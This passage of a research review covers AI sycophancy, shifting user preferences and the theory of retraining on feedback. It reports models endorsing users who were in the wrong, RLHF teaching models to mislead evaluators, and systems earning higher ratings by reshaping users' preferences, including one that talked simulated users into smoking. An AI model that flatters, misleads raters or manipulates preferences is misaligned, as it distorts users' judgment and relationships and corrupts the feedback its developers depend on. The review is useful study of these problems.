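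On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised rules rest on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. The revision also adds guidance on how to use memories and past conversations, which were among the suspected contributors to the April 2025 problem.

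Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the difference between a user's approval and their interests. In it, OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user would respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise those points without treating its guess as the user's decision. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the choice remains theirs. The man with the sore knee would likewise hear about the risk to his kidneys and then decide for himself.

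This rule is sensible for a conversation but hard to turn into a reward. A grader can check whether the model mentioned the kidneys much more easily than whether it correctly judged what this man would want on reflection, and his thumbs-up is not enough to tell. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

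The revision also drops most of the detailed style rules, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. This gives users more control over something that is mostly a matter of taste, but a model that learns to sound the way people like may also learn some flattery. The testers who had doubts about HH in April 2025 were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

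## Studies of users: changing preferences and misleading approval

A company that retrains a model on users' reactions assumes that people will want much the same things from the next version and that they approve of what is good for them. Researchers have tested the first assumption by going back to the same people weeks or years later. They have tested the second by measuring both how people rate the answers and how the conversations affect their judgment and relationships.

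### The same people two years later

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave and rated answers from 21 models. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of them took part again in September 2025. By then, 32.3% of this group used language models every day, up from 5.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Their stated wishes changed much less. When the researchers showed participants their old statements, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. The researchers also grouped the wishes by theme, and only requests for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025.

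The 92.0% may overstate how stable people's wishes are, because people easily agree with their own words. When participants could edit their statements, 46.8% did. The average edit was 121 characters, or about 20 words, which is a fair amount in a text of two to five sentences.

A blind trial provides stronger evidence, because it tested whether the old feedback was still useful. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the ratings from 2023. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, using DPO. The other also learned a code for each person: ten vectors that the system placed in front of the person's message, where words would normally go. It minimized

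α × (DPO loss with the person's own code) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic code)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the individual's code counts. The generic code is for people who haven't given any feedback.

Participants talked to both versions, to the original Llama, and to a Llama model whose prompt contained a written description of them. All four appeared side by side, without names.

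| Model | Share choosing its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Two-year-old feedback therefore still produced answers people liked better. Most of the gain came from preferences many people share, since the individual codes added only about 1.5 points. The written descriptions did badly partly because they led to shorter answers. Larger models might make better use of these descriptions.

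Some of this lasting preference was for longer answers. The trained models' first answers were 71 characters longer on average, and an answer's odds of being chosen were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the version with individual codes kept a significant advantage over the original Llama, while the pooled version lost more of its lead.

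### Simulated participants in the same trial

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's profile and statement. When the simulated participants held their own conversations, their overall ranking of the four models matched that of the real participants. But they picked the real person's favorite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o read the real person's conversations instead, it picked the favorite 40.1% of the time. By comparison, the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time.

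The order of the models also swayed the simulated participants. They ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last best in 7.2%, while real participants came close to an even split. Shuffling the order, as the researchers did, can cancel out this bias, but most individual judgments can still be wrong.

In conversations with real people, the model tended to become more sycophantic after the user became more agreeable, and vice versa. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more agreeable. A simulation like this one could therefore miss how flattery escalates in a real conversation. GPT-4o is an old model and its instructions here were simple, so purpose-built simulators may do better.

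### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

Preferences about daily life seem to change faster. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about subjects such as food, daily routines, planning and risk. They also named something new they intended to do within two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again in the next survey.

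The researchers had complete ratings for 470 planned events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of the events met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%).

The events may not have caused all of these changes. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for unrelated reasons, such as mood or carelessness, about 18% of events would meet the standard even if they had no effect. A three-point move is large, so 13% is probably too high, but chance could still explain part of the result. Participants also rated the same six preferences when a planned event fell through, so the data could show how often ratings move without the event.

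The panel and the two-year follow-up can both be right, because they measured different things. *PRISM-X* asked about general wishes for how an AI model should behave, and people can want honest, clear answers at almost any stage of life. The panel asked about specific preferences, especially those that participants expected to change. The man with the sore knee might endorse the same general statement in 2023 and 2025, but after a diagnosis of kidney disease he would want warnings that he used to find tiresome.

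Repeated retraining therefore suits preferences that many people share for a long time. It is a poor way to follow a change in one person's life, because that person needs different answers before the next release, and the change shouldn't alter everyone else's answers. Giving old feedback less weight in training doesn't solve this, because one person's change may go against the general trend. The assistant has to learn of the change from the conversation.

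### How well models notice a change

Li and colleagues tested whether models can track changing preferences, using six months of artificial conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some of these users mention a life event that changes a preference, but don't state the new preference. For example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks. The model must pick the best of five answers, one of which fits the old preference.

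Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. But the models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors must have had other causes, such as failing to find the relevant part of a long history. The researchers also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which lowered every score.

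When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the passages that a search picked out, its score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the search method. A conversation about a new job may never mention how the user likes to discuss ideas, so a search for that preference is unlikely to find that conversation.

Newer models took a smaller test of 200 questions. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5% right and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Gemini's accuracy by 11 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 22.

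An assistant could often get that sentence by asking. Asking also keeps it from assuming too much from an event, since many chief executives presumably still enjoy Socratic discussion. In *HorizonBench*, a language model decided what the new preference would be. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of them picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. The intended answers are therefore reasonable guesses, but real people don't always change in the expected direction.

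*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember what they have seen and ask for information they lack. The agents handle deliveries, local services and travel for 56 simulated users, whose preferences appear, disappear or change between tasks. With the full history and no extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 45.6% of tasks on average, but only 26.7% in all four attempts. The average was 42.7% when it had to rely on its own notes about the user. The tasks also require skill with tools, so misread preferences can't explain every failure.

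People seem to prefer systems that ask what they want over systems that infer it. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave methods that learn from explicit ratings or stated wishes an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits. Behavior was also an unreliable guide to preferences. The model people spoke to first, or the one they wrote to most, matched their stated favorite only about 30–39% of the time, not far above chance.

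### Whether using an assistant changes what people want

Using the assistant, like life events, can cause preferences to drift. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Their analysis covers the 992 people who completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. One had no information about the person, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third received a summary of a long survey the person had completed beforehand.

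In all three groups, people's ratings of how close they felt to the model rose by about 0.15 points a day, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a day. Personalization didn't measurably change these trends, although participants clearly noticed it. Participants also became more accepting of people seeking friendship from chatbots or telling them intimate things.

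The researchers attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone in the study talked to a model every day. Without a group that didn't, the researchers can't rule out other explanations, such as participants getting used to the questions or the topic changing each day.

Personalization did affect some attitudes to advice. On the first day, people with either personalized version were less inclined to follow the model's advice. The version with memory had nothing stored yet, so the instructions on how to personalize answers may have caused this. By the end, people who had used the version without personal information or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose model had the survey summary didn't show this drop for friends or experts, but only the difference for experts was statistically significant.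 The researchers suggest that a model working from a survey seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three lab studies in which 1,951 participants chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. In two of the studies, the researchers then ignored the choice and assigned partners at random for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

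Most of that gap comes from the human group moving toward human partners. By the study's counts, the share choosing an AI fell from 62.2% before the conversation to 45.5% after it in the human group, while in the AI group it started at 67.7% and rose by only about two points. People in the human group also found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. An easily available AI might therefore change people's preferences partly by replacing conversations with people that would have gone better than they feared.

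The researchers found a clearer shift toward AI in a study they ran with OpenAI. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, 981 participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a person, to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both.

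| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The group with non-personal topics had the same daily routine but barely changed, so what people talked about seems to matter more than how often they used ChatGPT.

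The result has weaknesses, though. The analysis includes fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The share choosing an AI at the start also ranged from 20.2% to 31.6% across groups, which could be due to chance or to who dropped out. Shi and colleagues adjusted for these initial differences, but dropouts could still have affected the comparison. The study also measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they talked to.

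A shift toward AI isn't necessarily harmful, since some participants may just have discovered that ChatGPT was useful. But it means later feedback comes from people whose preferences earlier versions have already influenced.

A model's manner can also influence users' preferences. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The three versions had the same tone instructions and differed only in how they treated the user's views.

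People normally preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, and they might be even smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose dilemmas where uncritical support could do the most damage. In these dilemmas, people might be acting unwisely, such as by neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

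### Whether people approve of what helps them

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

*PRISM-X* measured how training on such preferences changes a model's answers. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. Versions of Llama trained on people's ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than versions without this training, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for being specific. Participants also gave higher ratings to answers with more of these traits, by 4.9 points for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy, and 1.1 for acting like a friend.

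Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the trained versions' ratings, which averaged about seven points above those of the untrained ones. Greater specificity would account for about 2.2 of those points, sycophancy for 1.1 and friendliness for 0.7. These are only associations, but they suggest that the feedback taught the model something useful as well as some flattery, so a developer who discarded the feedback to avoid the flattery would also lose the useful part.

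Flattery from an AI can also affect how people behave toward others. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. In one post described by The Decoder, someone had left their trash hanging on a tree because the park had no trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

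The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a disapproving model. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

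| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Neither using a more machine-like tone nor labeling the reply as AI-written significantly reduced the effect on people's judgment. A company that retrained on ratings or return visits would favor the sycophantic model, as OpenAI did when it released the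 GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, so the disapproving replies may have caused part of the effect by making people more willing to apologize. In an extra study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. After a single conversation, the sycophantic model had not led people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a sycophantic model compares less favorably with a critical model than with a neutral one.

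Being more willing to apologize isn't always a benefit, either. In the imagined conflicts, a large group of outsiders had judged that the person was wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel that they weren't.

Other results are also more encouraging. In the three-week study, people's emotional well-being didn't differ between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so almost half chose a model that flattered them less. Those who chose the sycophantic model tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so many people can apparently tell pleasant advice from useful advice when asked about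 each separately.

In Naveed and Fain's experiment, versions told to flatter were rated no higher than the default model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with these findings, because default models are often sycophantic already. To get a neutral version of GPT-4o, Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove leftover praise and validation from its answers in a second step. Extra flattery may do little to raise approval of a model that already flatters, while removing the flattery could still lower approval.

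Ratings also depend on what the user expected. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had wanted to talk to an AI rated its empathy higher than people who had wanted a human but got an AI. The two groups' replies did not differ in empathy when a language model scored them. Most ratings of a live product come from people who chose to use it, so its developer may overestimate how well the same answers would suit everyone else.

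### Wrong answers and later ratings

Approval can mislead even when a question has a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The evaluators were trying to find errors, not seeking reassurance, so telling them to value accuracy over agreement would not have been enough.

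One remedy is to ask users for ratings later, when they know more. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers became much less satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate ratings once they learned whether their purchase met their requirement.

A delay probably helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The shoppers found out whether the television had the screen they wanted. In the three-week study of personal advice, people had time to reconsider, but users of the sycophantic model kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral model did. The study gave them no information showing that the advice had been one-sided. A developer could instead ask for a rating once the user has heard the other person's side of the quarrel. The man with the sore knee could rate the advice about ibuprofen after his next blood test.

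Even a well-informed rating would miss some effects. The drop in social satisfaction in the sycophantic group was only 0.19 points, and the researchers detected it only because they had a neutral group for comparison. A participant who felt slightly less satisfied with their friends would have had no reason to blame the chatbot, and might have rated it highly for being understanding. To detect this kind of harm, a developer has to compare randomly assigned groups over several weeks and measure more than users' opinions of the assistant.

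## What theory says about following preferences that change

When people's preferences change, a developer who keeps using old feedback partly trains the next model to fit preferences people no longer hold. Researchers have worked out, under simplified conditions, how quickly a model should forget old feedback. The problem is harder if the model causes the change, because it can then get better ratings by changing its users' preferences instead of improving its answers.

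### Giving old comparisons less weight

Ordinary DPO gives a two-year-old comparison as much weight as yesterday's. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which divides the past into time steps and multiplies each comparison's part of the loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the current step, t is the step in which someone made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the previous step has a weight of 1, one from 20 steps ago has 0.38, and one from 100 steps ago has less than 0.01. If γ is 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

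Suppose a company has the same number of comparisons from each of the last 100 steps, and people's preferences reversed 20 steps ago. Ordinary DPO would give 80% of the total weight to outdated comparisons. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the weight, so the new preferences outweigh the old ones.

If γ is too close to 1, the model adapts too slowly, and if γ is too low, the model learns from so few comparisons that chance has a large effect on the result. Over a long history, the weights on the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). With 20 comparisons per step, the total weight is equal to 400 comparisons when γ is 0.95 and 40 when γ is 0.5.

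Son and colleagues divide the model's error in the same way, into a learning error that comes from limited, noisy data and a tracking error that comes from changing preferences. With a suitable γ, they prove that the model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount that grows roughly as

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that determine the model's choices, B is a cap on the total change in preferences, and n is the number of comparisons. Four times as much change doubles this bound, and 16 times as much data halves it. Without any change in preferences, standard methods would cut their bound to a quarter with 16 times the data.

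The proof assumes a model much simpler than a full language model, in which log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed set of features. It also assumes that some data arrives in every step and that the developer knows B in advance. The suitable γ is 1 − √(B/(dT)), so a developer who can't predict how much preferences will change can't calculate it. The result is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing γ.

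Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on a small Llama 2 model with artificial changes in preferences. In one test, they took survey questions about global issues and gradually replaced American opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 steps. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs in line with the latest opinions, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model's preferences to another's. Non-stationary DPO led by as much as 20 points when the switch came late and affected most pairs. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

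These changes were much more drastic than the ones researchers have measured in people's general wishes for AI, and many of the tests reversed at least 70% of the labels. Some tests also used a γ calculated from the date of the switch, which a real developer wouldn't know.

A comparison's age is also a crude guide to whether it is still valid. A pharmacist's preference from 60 steps ago for the warning about ibuprofen would now have a weight of about 0.05, although the risk to the kidneys hasn't changed. A developer could avoid this by discounting judgments of style but not judgments of fact.

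*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses decaying weights within one long conversation, where the user's wishes can change from message to message. *ATLAS* (2026) regularly updates DPO's reference model. Its analysis of a simplified setting shows that the total shortfall can grow in proportion to time if the reference stays fixed, but grows more slowly with regular updates. The proof leaves out the check that decides whether to accept each new reference, which matters because repeated updates can add up to a large shift. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that a fixed reference limits drift but doesn't repair a reward that is out of date or easy to exploit.

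*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by having a model infer someone's current preferences from a few examples of their choices. Its theoretical analysis shows that the model can identify new preferences correctly if its input also includes how long the person took to choose.

### Whose preferences count when the model can change them

Son and colleagues treat the latest preferences as the right target and acknowledge that this is a choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens under different choices. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the AI acts at each step, and its action can change both the outside world and the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward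 function, so the same person can judge the same action differently before and after a change.

One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to write, but he would dislike the life of a poet once he was living it. Suppose the assistant advises him for three years. In any year in which he writes, he becomes disillusioned, and if he stops, his ambition returns. The ambitious man gives each year of poetry +10 points, the disillusioned man gives it −10, and both give a year without poetry 0. (These numbers are invented for simplicity.)

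| Assistant's plan | Judged by his initial preferences | Judged each year by his current preferences | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Encourage him for all three years | 30 | −30 | −30 |

To satisfy his initial preferences, the assistant should encourage him throughout. To satisfy his current preferences, it should leave him alone. To satisfy his final preferences, it should encourage him for two years and then let him stop, so that he looks back on his poetry with his old ambition. Carroll and colleagues find the same three strategies in their version of the example. More data about the man wouldn't settle which strategy is right, because the model already includes what he would think at every stage.

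### How training can reward influence and lock-in

Recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to maximizing current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who objects to conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100 points. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who would rate the next one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher from the third step on, when the total reaches −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

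A more general theorem covers cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the person's average long-run rating could be higher after the change than it could ever be without the change, training over a long enough period rewards the AI for causing it.

Shortening the period over which a system is optimized doesn't always help. A misleading headline can get a click immediately and reduce the user's trust only later, so a system optimized only for the next step will choose it. YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid such clickbait. Longer periods capture delayed harms, but they also give a system more time to benefit from changing the user.

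Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to maximizing final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A model can then get better ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information, even within a single answer. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF as an example of looking only one step ahead. The comparison fits a chat product better than paid rating, because returning users can come to like what earlier answers encouraged. This happened with simulated users whom an assistant talked into smoking.

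A reward model trained once and then used for a long time carries the opposite risk, preference lock-in. If someone initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on those preferences may keep encouraging the patterns, even if the person would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob had started out as a believer, a system maximizing his initial preferences would keep him one and, if he lost interest, try to convert him back.

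Retraining in rounds may not break the lock. The company would ask Bob again, and Bob, still a believer, would give the same answer.

### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious drawback in each.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's current preferences at each step | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
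| Their final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their initial preferences | Lock-in, and possibly years of misery for the poet |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping them develop further, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Their current preferences, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |
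| Their current preferences, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as doing nothing | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

A better formula probably wouldn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a tired woman doesn't want a digital trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would welcome the trainer's influence and condemn the conspiracy theories, so their judgment must depend on something the model leaves out, such as whether the change rests on true beliefs.

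These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that it often does. They have only a few possible states, and the researchers assume they know exactly how the person's preferences would change. The researchers also have to define what would happen if the AI did nothing, which is hard for an assistant that someone already uses every day. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

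### Replies to the model

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the last objective in the table is too conservative. Doing nothing always satisfies it, so an AI following it would often do nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and want developers to govern it. In their proposal, an AI improves a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change that person. For example, it shouldn't create lasting conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person should endorse the result on reflection.

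This matches how people judge teachers and therapists, who are supposed to change us. But Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement from the person's final point of view, and Bob the believer would endorse his own conversion. Protection against such cases would therefore have to come from Kanwal and Tran's other limits, such as those on manipulation and false beliefs. A developer would also have to decide how strict to make each limit and estimate states of mind that nobody can observe directly.

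*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes a similar view of which changes a model should follow. If people's later choices reflect better-formed preferences, the model should probably adapt. If people have just stopped considering some information, it may be better to keep following their earlier choices. The developer therefore has to know why the preferences changed, which a thumbs-up doesn't show.

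An AI can also influence the preferences of whole groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that people with similar preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could reward an AI for making its users more alike.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in without any incentive to manipulate. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of their values. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way toward the person's current values. The person's values move a fraction α toward the assistant's estimate and a fraction w toward the values that best suit current circumstances. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and one ignores friends' influence and random changes, the person's values end up behind by

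(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is 0 and the lag is v/w. With α = 0.2, the lag is five times as long if the assistant updates slowly (λ = 0.05) and 1.4 times as long if it updates quickly (λ = 0.5). Faster updating therefore shortens the lag, but in this simplified case it can't make the lag shorter than it would be without an assistant.

The model can also produce a "trust trap". People use the assistant more when it agrees with them, so they can keep relying on it while neither they nor the assistant keeps up with changes in the world.

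The lock-in follows largely from the assumption that an assistant pulls people toward their past values. A good assistant might instead tell them about new circumstances, which would increase w and shorten the lag. It is also debatable whether there is always a set of values that suits the times best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

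### Training on what users keep

A developer can run a feedback loop without collecting any ratings. People publish the AI answers they like, and the developer trains the next model on web pages that contain them. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that fine-tuning on selected outputs is a form of reinforcement learning, even though nobody has written down a reward.

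The proof compares fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE changes the model in the direction of

average of (reward × gradient of the output's log-probability)

The gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would most increase the output's probability. Suppose users keep 30 of 100 answers, and kept answers have a reward of 1 while discarded ones have 0. The discarded answers then add nothing to the average, so the update pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the 30 kept answers. Only the size of the step differs, because fine-tuning averages over 30 answers instead of 100. The proof also covers outputs from older models, if they are weighted to correct for the difference between the old and new models' probabilities.

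The equivalence holds whatever the reason for keeping an answer. The hidden reward favors correctness if people mostly post correct answers, but if they post answers that are funny or support their side of an argument, it favors those. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in the selection could build up over generations.

Their experiment shows how well the loop can work with a reliable selector. They gave a small Qwen model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, kept the solutions that a program had verified, and fine-tuned the next generation on them. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as the original in two domains and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans. But no users took part, and flattery has no effect on a program that checks plans.

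A developer therefore has less control than its official reward suggests. It can regain some by recording where training text came from, filtering out text that AI probably wrote, and testing each new model for behavior the developer never chose to reward. None of these steps is fully reliable, especially when the text came from another company's model.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with a share p of such claims and corrects the rest. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight from the usual training formula. If training reaches the best policy, the new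 share of agreeing answers is

p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If p is 20%, β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, agreement rises to 40%. After five rounds, each starting from the previous round's model and keeping the one-point advantage, it reaches 97%. But if agreement starts at 1%, it rises to just 2.7% after one round, because the model has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

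With gentle training, comparing the average rewards of corrections and agreeing answers is enough to tell which will become more common. Harder training gives more influence to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0, while one agreeing answer in ten is charming enough to score 5 and the others score −1. The average agreeing answer scores −0.4, so gentle training with β = 10 makes agreement slightly less common. Harder training with β = 1 makes agreement much more common because the few charming answers outweigh the rest, and a developer who checks only average scores would miss this.

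Shapira and colleagues trace the advantage to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer are above zero. A small bias in most comparisons isn't always enough. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections have the higher average reward.

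To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more samples made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest. Optimizing for human preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy.

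The proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim:

λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the one-point example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction prevents agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. They did not test it in a full training run, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

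The penalty needs a detector to recognize agreement with false claims, including subtle agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already has. If each round starts from the latest release, any agreement the detector misses in one round becomes acceptable in the next. Developers could avoid this by comparing every new version with the same early model.

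Shapira and colleagues also suspect, though they haven't tested it, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as users do, because someone with a false belief will probably prefer an answer that matches it.

### Constant learning or fixed principles

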